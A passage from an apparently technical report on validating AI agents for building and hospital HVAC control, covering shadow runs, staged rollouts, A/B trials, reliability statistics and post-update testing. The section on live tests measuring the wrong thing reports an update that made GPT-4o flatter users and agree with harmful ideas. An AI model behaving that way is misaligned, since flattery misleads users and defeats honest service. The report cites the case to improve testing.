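The event a system predicts can also be more or less common in live use than in the test data. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports a silent deployment in May and June 2020 in which 10.1% of examinations preceded a deterioration within four days, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test set. This difference affects how far staff can trust an alert. If a system catches 80% of real events and wrongly flags 20% of other cases, about half of its alerts are correct when the event rate is 20.3%, but fewer than a third are correct when it is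 10.1%.

In trials like the one in Toronto, the team can compare the model's predictions with what happens to the patients. When a building controller runs in shadow, the team can't observe the effect of a command to close a valve unless somebody closes it. Shadow operation therefore provides much stronger evidence about agents that predict or classify than about agents that control. For the data hall's alarm filter, the owner can count the real faults that the new version would have dismissed, because staff investigate those alarms anyway.

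That comparison works only if staff do not see the candidate's output. If engineers repair a pump because of its warning, nobody will know whether the pump would have failed. Kwong and colleagues hid the model's predictions from the clinicians for this reason.

Building owners cannot yet adopt a standard procedure for shadow operation from medicine. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a worldwide review, which found that hospitals differ greatly in how they run silent trials and what they measure, and that clear guidelines are lacking.

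### The dispute over heating and cooling

Zech and colleagues reject shadow operation for buildings: "Shadow deployment does not work for HVAC." They give no separate argument for this, but the rest of their paper suggests one. They write that a policy's behaviour emerges from its interaction with the building and that thermal feedback is slow. A candidate policy in shadow operation has no such interaction because it doesn't control the building.

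The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* treats shadow operation as a standard gate, after tests in a digital twin and before limited live use. Its examples are communication networks and drones. It proposes a "shadow-risk score" for each decision:

Δₜ = Ĉ(sₜ, aₜ_new) − Ĉ(sₜ, aₜ_old)

Here Ĉ is a model's estimate of the cost of an action, and a positive score means that the candidate's choice looks riskier than the old controller's. Both estimates start from the same state sₜ, which the old controller produced, so the score has the same weakness as the log. Suppose Ĉ looks five minutes ahead and counts any temperature above 23.5 degrees as a cost. Candidate B's proposal would warm the room only from 22 to 22.1 degrees, so its score would be zero in every cycle, even if the run lasted all summer.

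The score would still catch a candidate that proposed something immediately dangerous, and an owner could give Ĉ a longer horizon. But a low score is not evidence that the candidate can run the building, and the textbook's sequence of gates puts limited live use after shadow mode.

### A shadow run on 104 hotel units

Ali and colleagues built a system that runs on one small computer per hotel and works in five-minute cycles. Its three learning components are a forecaster that predicts the next temperatures, a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses how far to open each chilled-water valve, and a baseline model that estimates how much energy the building would have used under its old controls. A separate program collects the readings and is the only one that communicates with the building management system. It writes a command to a unit only if an operator's register lists that unit as live.

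The first generation of the agent learnt in a simulator made from the hotel's records and does not change in use. The second learns every night from the building's recorded data. Both have run only in shadow. The first has run beside the existing controls on 104 units in one hotel since 19 September 2026, so its live results come from a single autumn. The paper also describes a sixty-day campaign, which was a replay of recorded data and took two and a half days to run.

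The early live results mostly concern perception and timing. The system returned its decisions in less than 0.2 seconds, well within the five-minute cycle. The agent generally proposed more cooling when rooms were warmer, with a correlation of 0.55. None of the commands written to the building came from the agent.

The run also revealed problems with fan-coil units, the small units that cool single rooms. The agent had never trained on this type of unit and tended to swing the valves between extreme positions. The fan was off in 23% of the cycles for these units, whereas in the historical data the fans had always appeared to be on. An open valve cools the room very little when the fan is off, so an agent that treats the fan as on will mispredict the effect of its command. Energy use could not be compared because the energy meter was awaiting repair.

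The hotel's fan problem is similar to the problem with the JPEG files in Toronto. Replaying the historical data would not have exposed it, because the error was in that data. Zech and colleagues encountered similar faults in their own projects, where sensors failed silently and timestamps did not line up.

The conditions for taking control are less convincing. The software can promote a unit from shadow to active after five hours if the agent's predicted violation rate is below 40%, and an operator can also promote it. The software automatically demotes the unit if the measured rate reaches 60%. The promotion test has to use a predicted rate because the old controller causes the violations that occur during a shadow run. Five hours is only 60 cycles, and a run that started at noon would end before the evening.

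These thresholds may be reasonable in a hotel. In the team's simulator, one unit's comfort violations fell from 57.4% under the historical controls to 42.3% under the agent, so 40% is better than normal service if the two measures are comparable. The same thresholds would be far too lenient for an isolation room. The operator's register adds a second barrier, since a promoted unit receives no commands until its status is live.

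Ali and colleagues set a longer period and stricter conditions for the second generation. Over four weeks, its typical proposal must stay within 5 percentage points of the first generation's, fewer than 10% of proposals may be at the extremes, and the error log must stay empty. Its estimates of future results must become more accurate, and its larger departures from the existing controls must be in the physically right direction at least as often as in the first week. The paper reports no interim results.

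Because this agent learns every night, a four-week run could cover 28 slightly different versions, each running for no more than a day. The 5-point condition limits the drift, but it applies to the median, so half the proposals could be further away. An owner of a tier 3 or tier 4 building should freeze the candidate before the shadow run begins and treat later learning as a new update.

After the shadow run, the team plans an active pilot that compares alternate days. They calculate that it would take four weeks to measure a 10% energy saving to within about 5 percentage points either way, at 68% confidence. Measuring a 5% saving with the same relative precision would take about four months. A longer shadow run could not replace the pilot, because an agent in shadow operation does not control the building and so does not change its metered energy use.

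Ali and colleagues write that shadow evidence concerns the agent's advice and that only an active pilot can provide evidence about comfort and energy. This distinction resolves much of the dispute. Zech and colleagues are right if a shadow run is meant to predict how the building will behave, but the fans in the hotel and the image files in Toronto contradict any claim that it has no use.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the delay is worthwhile. In an office, a limited rollout to three rooms would reveal within a day or so that the agent had misread a fan, and the only harm would be a few warm afternoons. Zech and colleagues' route from simulation to cautious deployment is sensible there, and tier 2 omits shadow operation for the same reason. In tiers 3 and 4, the first live command from an agent that misreads its sensors could stop the cooling in an operating theatre, so a few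 weeks of shadow operation to find the error first is worthwhile.

### Partial remedies

The most direct remedy is to give the candidate a simulated building to control. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) do this for robots in *Governed Capability Evolution*, because two versions cannot move the same arm at once. Their shadow stage exposed 40% of the regressions that isolated tests had missed. In a building, the candidate could control a digital twin in simulated six-hour runs, with a new run starting from the live readings every hour. Candidate B's simulated room would pass 24 degrees after 100 minutes.

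Each simulated run has to last longer than the harm takes to develop. If the engineers reset the twin to the real room's temperature every five minutes, candidate B would never get beyond 22.1 degrees.

A twin built from the building's own records can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Valves open when rooms are hot, so a model based only on patterns in the data may predict that opening a valve makes a room hot. Ali and colleagues had this problem with their first simulator, which mostly looked up similar moments in the hotel's history. For 26 of 45 units, it predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. They added a rule that fixed the direction of the effect, and later abandoned the simulator.

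During a shadow run, engineers can detect some of these errors by also running the current version in the twin and comparing the result with the real building. A good match is only weak evidence that the twin is accurate, because the candidate may take the building into conditions that the current version avoids.

A second remedy is for operators to review the disagreements. They can't review all of them, since 104 units on a five-minute cycle produce almost 30,000 proposals a day. Software can group consecutive disagreements into episodes and select the largest, along with every limit breach and a random sample of the rest. Reviewers should see both commands without knowing which version produced each, or they may favour the version they are used to.

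Their task is to decide which command was better, because the candidate can be right to disagree with the old controller. A candidate that copied the old controller perfectly would save no energy. Ali and colleagues therefore count how many departures of at least 5 percentage points go in the physically correct direction, such as more cooling for a room that is too warm. An experienced operator can add facts that the sensors don't record, such as a ward being closed for cleaning. But operators are also guessing what would have happened next, and for slow changes in temperature their guesses may be no better than a digital twin's predictions.

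The third remedy is to continue the shadow run until it has covered the conditions that matter. The textbook recommends continuing until the risk score is stable across different kinds of traffic and equipment failures, yet one of its worked examples requires only 48 hours of replay, which might not include a weekend. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that ran from January to June 2024 and covered 1,052 admissions, with results calculated monthly. Monthly results are useful for buildings too, because a six-month average can hide that a candidate gets worse as the weather warms.

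Rare events are much harder to cover. If an event happens on average λ times a year, at random, the chance of seeing at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−λT)

A three-month shadow run has a 22% chance of including an event that happens once a year on average, such as a serious power cut. The chance rises to 63% over a full year and reaches 95% after three years. Because waiting for these events is impractical, a hospital can schedule its next standby-generator test or chiller shutdown during the shadow run. The candidate will then receive real readings from a disturbed building while the conventional controller and the staff handle the disturbance.

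A shadow run that covers all four seasons takes a year, so a supplier that releases a version every month would never finish one before the next release. A compromise is to approve the candidate only for conditions that occurred during its shadow run. If outdoor temperatures ranged from 4 to 19 degrees during an autumn run, the conventional controller would take over outside that range, and the candidate would return to shadow operation until engineers had reviewed its proposals for colder or hotter days.

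## Limited rollout in real buildings

In a limited rollout, the candidate version controls real equipment for the first time, but only a small part of it. Unlike in shadow operation, the building responds to the candidate's own commands. This would make it easy to tell apart candidates A and B, whose shadow logs were identical. If each controlled an empty storeroom for 100 minutes, candidate A's room would be at about 23.3 degrees and levelling off, while candidate B ignores the temperature, so its room would be at 24 degrees and still warming as fast as at the start.

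### Ways to limit exposure

The owner first decides how much equipment to hand over. The hotel system that Ali and colleagues built lets the owner do this one unit at a time, but other systems are harder to divide. Mender, which sells software for updating devices, warns that devices in a larger system, such as HVAC, are known to work only if they all run the same version. Its software can therefore update all of them or none. The smallest sensible trial uses equipment that can fail without affecting the rest, such as the office wing's separate chiller in update B.

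Starting in a single room is safe, but it is a poor way to measure savings. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (2026) cites a conference paper titled "Small HVAC control demonstrations in larger buildings often overestimate savings". One likely reason is that heat passes through walls. Suppose the candidate lets one office fall to 19 degrees while the offices around it stay at 21. The trial office's meter shows a saving of 10 kilowatt-hours a day, but the neighbouring offices use 6 more because they are partly heating it, so the building saves only 4.

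A simple way to limit the rollout is by hours. The candidate can start by running only on weekday mornings, when engineers are at work and have the rest of the day to fix a problem. Nights and weekends need a separate trial later, because an agent that works well in a full office may behave unexpectedly in an empty one.

The owner can also limit how far the candidate's commands may differ from the conventional controller's. If the conventional controller would cool the water to 7 degrees, a local controller could keep the candidate's setpoint between 6.5 and 7.5 degrees in the first week. As in shadow operation, engineers should log the candidate's original commands, because one that always requests 12 degrees will be held at 7.5 and appear to work normally. They should treat long periods at a limit as a warning sign.

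A more elaborate method limits the total harm. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, restrict a learned controller's actions so that at every step h its running cost stays within a set allowance of the trusted controller's:

J_h ≤ (1 + λ) J_h† + hb

J_h is the learned controller's total cost so far, and J_h† is what the trusted controller's total would have been. The owner chooses the percentage allowance λ and the fixed allowance b for each step. The guarantee depends on knowing how sharply the building and its costs can react to a command, and the experiments tested scheduling computing work rather than cooling. The guarantee also has a weakness for safety because it applies to a running total. If cost means degrees above the temperature limit, b is 0.01 per hour and the trusted controller never exceeds the limit, a learned controller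 that stays within the limit for 1,000 hours builds up an allowance of 10 degree-hours. It could then use the whole allowance by overheating a server room by 10 degrees for an hour.

On-site staff help only if they have enough time to intervene before harm occurs. They do with the office chiller but not in an isolation room, so the first trial there has to take place with no patient in the room. Engineers should also record every intervention as a failure of the updated agent. Otherwise, an agent that an attentive engineer has corrected five times will look safe enough to run without an engineer present.

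The table gives one possible schedule for update B, if the supplier wanted to release the same retrained policy to other customers. The periods are illustrative.

| What the candidate controls | Shortest period | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|
| One office chiller on weekdays from 9 to 5, within half a degree of the conventional setpoint | Two weeks | No interventions, and little time spent at the limits |
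| The same chiller day and night, within 2 degrees | Four weeks | No more compressor starts than before |
| Chillers in five buildings with different plant and uses | Six weeks, including hot days | No new kind of fault in any building |
| A tenth of the remaining buildings | Two weeks | Failures no more common than in buildings on the old version |
| All the buildings | | |

Owners of critical equipment usually want to start with the least critical part of it. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes moving from shadow operation to supervised control of "a non-critical subset of the infrastructure", and then to wider use. This limits the harm from early mistakes. However, the non-critical racks may run cooler than the critical ones, and an agent version that manages them well could still be too slow for racks that overheat in five minutes. The move to critical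 equipment therefore needs its own small trial.

### One fault in thousands of buildings

Suppliers also have to limit how many customers receive an update at once. Suppose a supplier has 5,000 customers with one building each, and an update fails in the 2% of buildings that have an unusual pipe layout. If the supplier updates them all at once, 100 buildings develop the same fault on the same night. Ten on-call engineers who need two hours per building would take 20 hours to fix them all. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was a failure of this kind on a much larger scale.

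Suppose instead that the supplier updates 10 buildings, then 100 more, then 1,000 more, then the rest, and stops as soon as a step produces a failure. If a fault affects a fraction f of buildings, the chance that n randomly chosen buildings include at least one affected building is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 2%, the first step has only an 18% chance of revealing the fault, but the first two steps together have an 89% chance. On average, the fault affects about four buildings instead of 100, and the ten engineers can deal with them in two hours.

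Limited rollout works only if the fault appears before the supplier takes the next step. A supplier that waits a day between steps will catch an agent that crashes at startup but miss one that slowly wears out a compressor.

Choosing the early buildings deliberately is better than choosing them at random. If the supplier knows which customers have the unusual layout, it can include one of them in the first ten and be certain to expose the fault. The early buildings should also cover the main makes of equipment, climates and uses. Relying on volunteers instead is risky, because they probably have newer equipment and more engineers than other customers.

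### What live trials have found

The tests that DeepMind, Google and Trane described in 2022 are still among the most informative. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* reports two tests of about three months each, one at a chiller plant that cooled several university buildings and the other at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned agent and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days, so in each fortnight both ran once on every day of the week.

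Alternation makes the weather only roughly equal for the two controllers, so the researchers sorted the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the controllers only within each group. Suppose, for example, that the conventional controller uses 100 kilowatts in mild hours and 200 in hot ones, and the agent uses 10% less in both. If 60% of the agent's hours are mild but only 40% of the conventional controller's are, the raw averages are 126 kilowatts for the agent and 160 for the conventional controller. The agent would seem to save 21% instead of 10%.

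The researchers also discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions were still affecting the plant. The agent saved about 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed-use building. These savings may be conservative, because the team tuned the conventional controller before the trial.

The trials also limited exposure in several of the ways described above. The conventional controller ran the plant by default, and the agent could take over only after an operator switched it on. Control returned to the conventional controller automatically if the agent broke a limit by too much or failed to produce a command. Both teams could also switch the agent off by hand. The agent had to obey 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the resulting temperatures, flows and other readings. Some of these limits contradicted each other, which at times left the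 agent with no permitted command. The engineers discovered the contradictions during the live trial, even though they and the facility managers had drawn up the list in advance.

The agent saved least when the weather was hot and the load was high, probably because equipment near full capacity leaves little room for improvement. A bad command could also do the most harm in those hours, and the trials included fewer of them than a summer would because they ran between seasons.

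There has been even less testing in homes. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, found only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed trials of reinforcement learning in residential buildings, 30 of them from one study. They ran a reinforcement learning controller and a model predictive controller for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. The model predictive controller planned a day ahead using a physical model of the house and revised the plan every hour.

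| | Ordinary thermostat | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
| Energy saving, adjusted for indoor temperature as well | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |

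In the first row of savings, reinforcement learning is slightly ahead, but much of its saving came from keeping the house colder than the occupants wanted. Their preferred temperature averaged 19.5 degrees, and they reported discomfort three times during the month, first on the second day. When Mulayim and colleagues removed the benefit of a colder house from the comparison, the other controller came out ahead, though neither difference was statistically significant. The intervals are wide because 23 days is a short trial, even for measuring something as common as energy use.

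The comparison is also weaker because the controllers didn't all run in the same winter. The thermostat and predictive control alternated during the winter of 2022–23, while reinforcement learning ran in early 2025. Adjusting for temperature can't remove every difference between the two winters.

Trials in data centres report larger savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 study reporting that a controller trained on recorded data cut energy use in a working data centre by 14% to 21%. It also reports that researchers criticised Google's well-known 2016 claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy because nobody outside the company could review or reproduce it. Baselines also differ so much that comparisons mean little. Ullah and colleagues cite a review in which savings from machine learning ranged from 2% to 89%. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*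 (2026) describes learned control in production-scale data centres as still in its early stages. The evidence from hospitals is even more limited, and R-Zero's figures come from the company itself.

The agents in these trials kept changing, which is a problem for anyone deciding on an update. The team at the two chiller plants retrained its agent every day, and the agent tried less certain commands 5% of the time. The agent in the Indiana house adjusted itself every midnight, and by the end of the month its model implied that sunshine cooled the house. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers replaced their agent about three weeks into the experiment because a heat lamp was giving off less heat than the people and equipment it was meant to simulate. They replaced it again six days later. These are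 reasonable ways to develop a controller, but the results come from a series of versions. An owner who wants evidence about one candidate has to freeze it, as in shadow operation.

### Whether A/B tests are possible in buildings

Zech and colleagues call A/B tests "impossible" in buildings because conflicting strategies in neighbouring occupied zones could waste energy and make people uncomfortable. They are right about neighbouring zones. If one version heats an office while another cools the office next door, the two will counteract each other through the wall, making both results unreliable.

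The trials at the two chiller plants avoided this by comparing days instead of zones. Only one controller ran each plant at a time, so no conflict between controllers caused discomfort, and the comparison produced usable figures at both sites. The claim by Zech and colleagues is therefore too broad.

Alternating days has its own difficulty, which is that buildings remember. If a room's temperature responds with a time constant τ, the fraction of the previous controller's effect that remains after t hours is

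e^(−t/τ)

For a water loop with a time constant of 30 minutes, discarding the first two hours of data after each switch between controllers removes about 98% of the previous controller's effect. For a heavy building with a time constant of 20 hours, 90% of the effect remains after two hours, and it takes 46 hours to fall to 10%. An agent in such a building could look efficient by letting the rooms warm up late in the evening, since the conventional controller would have to cool them the next day. Engineers could instead alternate controllers weekly and discard the first two days of each week, but they would lose over a quarter of their data.

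Daily alternation is also unsuitable for isolation rooms. A three-month trial involves about 90 handovers, and the supply and exhaust fans could briefly fall out of balance during each one.

Suppliers with many customers can do better by choosing at random which buildings get the update first. The buildings still waiting are the comparison group. Medical researchers use the same design, called a stepped-wedge trial, when every hospital will eventually get a new treatment. The design adds little work to a staged rollout. The two versions never run in the same building at the same time, so they can't interfere with each other through its walls. Each building also switches only once, so engineers can discard the first few days after the switch and lose little data. However, the design needs dozens of reasonably similar buildings, so a hospital with one unusual ventilation plant can't use it.

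### How many clean hours are enough

A/B tests can measure energy use because every hour provides some information about it. Dangerous failures are so rare that most trials will have none, so a trial must run long enough for their absence to be convincing. If such failures happen at random, the rule of three implies that it takes about 30,000 hours without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours. That would take almost three and a half years in one building, or 300 hours (less than two weeks) in a hundred buildings.

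By this standard the published trials are very short. Alternating days for three months gives an agent about 1,100 hours of control at each plant. Even if neither plant had a dangerous failure, their combined result would rule out only failures more frequent than about one a month. The 23 days in Indiana would rule out only failures more frequent than about one every eight days.

The shortcut with 100 buildings assumes that they fail independently, which is doubtful when they run the same software in the same weather. Suppose an update contains a fault that stops the ventilation when the clocks go back in autumn. The fault occurs once every 8,760 hours in each building, so the update fails the target. Because all the buildings change their clocks on the same night, a 300-hour trial that starts on a random day has a 97% chance of missing the fault, however many buildings take part. If each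 building changed its clock on its own random date, a 300-hour trial of 100 buildings would have only a 3% chance of missing it.

Running an agent in four buildings for a full year would provide about 35,000 hours, including the clock change and every season. But the trial would cover only four layouts, so it might miss a fault that affects 2% of buildings. A supplier therefore needs long trials in a few buildings and short trials in many, with the short ones at different times of year. Monthly releases make this difficult, because collecting 30,000 hours on one version within a month takes at least 42 buildings, and all those hours would come from the same month.

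Even this target is too lenient for isolation rooms. Twelve rooms run for 105,120 hours a year, so a rate of one in 10,000 hours would mean about ten dangerous failures every year. Showing that the rate is low enough for a hospital would take millions of hours of operation.

The solution is to rely on two protections instead of one. If the agent gives a dangerous command less than once in 100 hours, and an independent interlock fails to stop it less than once in 100 times, dangerous failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours. Showing the first takes about 300 hours without a dangerous command, and showing the second takes about 300 successful trips of the interlock. An engineer could do both within weeks. However, the two protections must be independent, and the interlock must cover the particular failure. A pair of fan limits that both allow the exhaust to fall below the supply would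 not help here.

### What earlier evidence can add

A hospital starts a live trial with some evidence about the candidate from offline tests, simulation and perhaps shadow operation. *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, examines how far such evidence can replace live hours. The paper mainly concerns software for aircraft and similar systems, with targets as low as one failure in a billion hours. A billion hours of testing would take more than 100,000 years.

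They used Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and revise it as evidence arrives. Someone who starts with almost no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should put the chance of another s clean hours at

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 300 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 300 without one. After 30,000 failure-free hours in isolation rooms, the chance that all twelve rooms will go a full year without a failure is about 22%.

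Better prior evidence improves these odds. In the simplest version of the calculation, it counts as T₀ extra failure-free hours, and the 95% bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(T₀ + t). If the hospital's earlier tests counted as 20,000 hours, it would need only 10,000 more. But nobody can determine T₀ from a simulation log, because a simulation with the wrong heat capacity could run for a million hours and add nothing to T₀ for emergencies. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that good engineering practice, formal proofs and experience with similar systems can raise confidence, but they doubted that such evidence could justify a very low failure rate.

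Littlewood, Strigini, Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao found in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020) that engineers can be too optimistic about a new version if they use their beliefs about the old one as the prior, even if they are certain that the new version is at least as reliable. They may make this mistake because the record of the version in service seems like the best prior evidence, particularly if the update only fixes bugs.

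For example, suppose the engineers think the old version is equally likely to be bad, failing once in 100 hours, or good, failing once in a million hours. The update fixes the worst faults, so a bad version becomes a mediocre one that fails once in 10,000 hours, and a good version stays good. The updated version then runs for 1,000 hours without a failure.

The candidate can't be bad in the way the engineers' old beliefs assume, but it may be mediocre. A mediocre version had a 90% chance of getting through the 1,000 hours, so the probability that the candidate is mediocre has fallen only from 50% to 48%. Engineers who reuse their old beliefs will decide that it is almost certainly good, because a bad version would have had a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of lasting that long. The candidate's expected failure rate is about 33 times the one they calculated.

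The old version's record is still useful for deciding what to test. The candidate should be tested first on the nights, rooms and faults that caused trouble before. But to estimate the failure rate, a cautious owner of a tier 3 or tier 4 building would start counting again from zero after each update.

### When a live test measures the wrong thing

Running an update for more hours or in more buildings doesn't help if nobody measures the harm. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an example from GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. An update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, including when they were angry or had harmful ideas. OpenAI released it in late April 2025 and began to withdraw it within days.

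Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small group of users in an A/B test, and the results suggested that they liked it. Offline tests also looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the other results. People tend to like flattery, so user approval was a poor way to detect it, and a larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

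Building owners could easily make this mistake with energy and complaints, which they already measure. Suppose a candidate saves energy in winter by bringing less fresh air into a ward. The rooms get warmer and less draughty, so complaints fall along with the energy bill. Infections might rise, but they would appear weeks later, and staff would have little reason to connect them with the ventilation. The house in Indiana is a milder case, since anyone who looked only at weather-adjusted energy use would have preferred the controller that kept the occupants coldest.

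Before the trial starts, owners should therefore choose measurements that would detect the worst credible harm, which set the update's tier. For update C, they should record the pressure difference at the door of each isolation room often enough to catch a reversal that lasts a few seconds. Lower energy use shouldn't count in the candidate's favour until that record shows no reversals. After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking releases on the basis of testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. A hospital could let its plant operators block updates in the same way, because an operator who thinks a fan sounds wrong may have noticed something that no sensor records.

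## Verification after the update, and rollback

Tests before an update run on a copy of the candidate, usually on the supplier's computers. Post-update verification checks the copy installed in the building and includes tracing the effects of its commands through to the air in the rooms. In industrial automation, standard 62381 from IEC (2024), the international standards body for electrical equipment, likewise separates factory tests from site tests, which include a test of how the parts work together.

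### Whether the approved version is running

A candidate that passed every earlier test can still be installed incorrectly, for example if a technician copies an old prompt or grants an extra permission. Engineers can check the files with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The supplier records the hashes of the model, prompt, tools and settings when the owner approves the candidate, and an engineer computes them again on the building's computer to check that they match.

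Permissions need a separate check because they are stored in the building automation system, not in the agent's files. For update C, the approved list adds 24 points, which are the supply and exhaust settings of twelve isolation rooms. If the exported list shows 25, the engineer should stop. With a hosted language model, the hospital has no file to fingerprint, so it can only rerun its critical cases and compare the answers, which is weaker evidence.

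### A test sequence for update C

Each isolation room receives 400 cubic metres of air an hour and exhausts 500. Suppose the design pressure is 10 pascals below the corridor's. Under NHS Scotland's hospital ventilation guidance, *SHTM 03-01 Part B* (2022), existing systems should keep at least 80% of their design pressure, so a room fails if the difference drops below 8 pascals.

Engineers have to measure the pressure itself, because airflow readings are too coarse. The air that leaks in around the door roughly follows

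ΔP ≈ 10 × (Q / 100)²

where ΔP is the pressure difference in pascals and Q is the exhaust minus the supply, in cubic metres an hour. If the agent trims the exhaust by only 4%, from 500 to 480, Q falls to 80 and the pressure difference to 6.4 pascals, which is a clear failure. A flow meter accurate to 5% could miss this, since its error can reach 25 cubic metres an hour. The formula also exposes a weakness in the limit suggested for offline tests, that exhaust exceed supply by at least 50. That limit would allow a difference of 2.5 pascals, and the hospital needs a limit of about 90. Real gaps follow a slightly gentler curve, so engineers should measure it in one room before they fix the number.

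The sequence starts in one empty room. Apart from the 8 pascals, its figures are illustrative.

| Step | What the engineers do | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the hashes and permissions, and use the agent's login to try to switch a store-room light that is not on its list | Everything matches, and the automation system refuses the command |
| 2 | Measure the pressure with a calibrated hand-held gauge while the conventional controller runs | The gauge shows about 10 pascals, and the wall sensor agrees to within 0.5 |
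| 3 | Partly close the exhaust damper by hand | The nurses' alarm sounds at 8 pascals, and the interlock cuts off the supply air at 5 |
| 4 | Give the candidate control, then open and close the door | The pressure difference is back above 8 pascals within a minute and stays steady for half an hour |
| 5 | Freeze the agent's pressure reading at 10 pascals and partly close the damper again | A second sensor raises the alarm, and the conventional controller takes over |
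| 6 | Switch the exhaust fan to manual while the candidate keeps sending commands | The fan speed does not change |
| 7 | Disconnect the agent's network, reconnect it, then cut and restore the power | The conventional controller takes over each time, the exhaust starts before the supply, and the approved version reloads |
| 8 | Roll back | The pressure difference never falls below 8 pascals |
| 9 | Repeat steps 2 to 5 in the other eleven rooms, then run all twelve together | Every room with its door closed stays above 8 pascals |

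The simulated sensor failure in step 5 is easy to do badly. Pulling the tube off a pressure sensor makes it read zero, which indicates that the room has lost its protection, so the agent exhausts more air. That wastes energy but harms nobody. A frozen reading is more dangerous because it stays normal whatever the fans do. An offset can be even worse. If the sensor reads 4 pascals too high, an agent that holds the reading at 10 is holding the room at 6, and its log shows no fault. Engineers can simulate this by adding 4 pascals to the reading in the controller. The airflow would differ from normal by only about 23 cubic metres an hour, again within the flow meter's error, so the hospital needs a second pressure sensor to detect the offset.

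Michaels proposes something similar for New York's buildings. She wants reviewers to test what happens when the cloud service is down, a sensor gives false readings or the software misclassifies something.

Step 6 reflects an existing hospital requirement. NHS Scotland wants staff to be able to switch the fan of a critical ventilation system to a fixed speed by hand, without unlocking a panel, if the control system or its software develops a fault. An agent with permission to write fan speeds might override a manual setting a few seconds later, so the candidate has to keep sending commands during the test.

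The pass conditions concern sounds, fan speeds and pressures because a software log shows only what the software sent. Fire-alarm engineers have the same problem. Cunningham Security's *When Must a Commercial Fire Alarm Be Retested After Repairs or Upgrades* (2026), an alarm installer's guide, points out that a panel's history can show that a circuit switched on but cannot prove that a strobe flashed.

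### Retesting after fire-alarm software changes

NFPA 72, the fire-alarm code of the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), has a rule for software changes that building owners could adapt for agents. Hart (2021), in *Determining the extent of fire alarm acceptance testing*, gives the example of an owner adding three detectors to a panel. This usually requires a change to the site-specific software, which holds the building's own addresses and logic. The contractor must then test the new detectors, every function known to be affected, such as sirens or lift controls, and 10% of the detectors and other initiating devices that the change should not have affected, up to 50 devices. Cunningham Security (August 2026) gives the same figures for recent editions.

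The extra sample is meant to catch side effects that a small edit can have elsewhere. It should be random and include at least one device on each circuit. In Hart's case, the panel had 50 devices but belonged to a network of more than 1,000. The sample could therefore be 5 devices or 50, depending on whether devices on that panel trigger actions at other panels.

A sample of this size usually catches widespread errors but often misses isolated ones. If a faulty download scrambled half the addresses on a 50-device panel, a random sample of five would expose it about 97% of the time. If it altered 10 devices out of 1,000, a sample of 50 would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

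A different rule covers changes to a panel's executive software, the general program that runs it. Cunningham Security describes the recent baseline as a 10% functional test that includes at least one device on every input and output circuit. Since the 2022 edition, a qualified person must also be on site to verify correct operation after a remote change to either kind of software, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. TheBigRedGuide, a security-industry publication, reports that the 2025 edition still does not allow anyone to start an update and leave it unchecked. Local authorities decide which edition applies, so an owner has to check with them.

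For update C, the hospital would use the same approach and test all 24 new fan settings. If the agent could already write to 600 other points, the hospital would also test a random sample of 50 of those. The testing would take a few days, which is reasonable for tier 4.

### Integrated tests and hospital ventilation

Systems that pass their own tests can still fail to work together. *Fire Prevention Design Bulletin #0003* (2026), from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a kitchen's fire suppression system and a fire-alarm panel, which may each pass, but only a joint test shows whether the suppression system will trigger the alarm. The bulletin follows the 2024 edition of NFPA 4, the standard for testing such systems together. High-rise buildings need a joint test before they open and then normally at least every ten years. Existing buildings also need one when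 the owner adds or modifies systems or changes site-specific software. NFPA has since issued a 2027 edition.

The test plan includes a matrix that lists every input and the outputs it should cause. For update C, one row might specify that a fire alarm in the isolation wing closes the exhaust dampers to stop smoke spreading. If the agent then detects the fall in pressure and reopens the dampers, it and the fire panel would each be working as designed, so only a joint test would reveal the conflict.

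NHS Scotland classes the ventilation in hospital isolation rooms, operating suites and level 3 containment laboratories as critical. These systems are inspected every quarter and verified more fully at least once a year. The yearly check measures every supply and extract airflow and the pressure differences between rooms, and tests the control functions. A system that fails should not return to service, and a refurbished system needs the same full validation as a new one.

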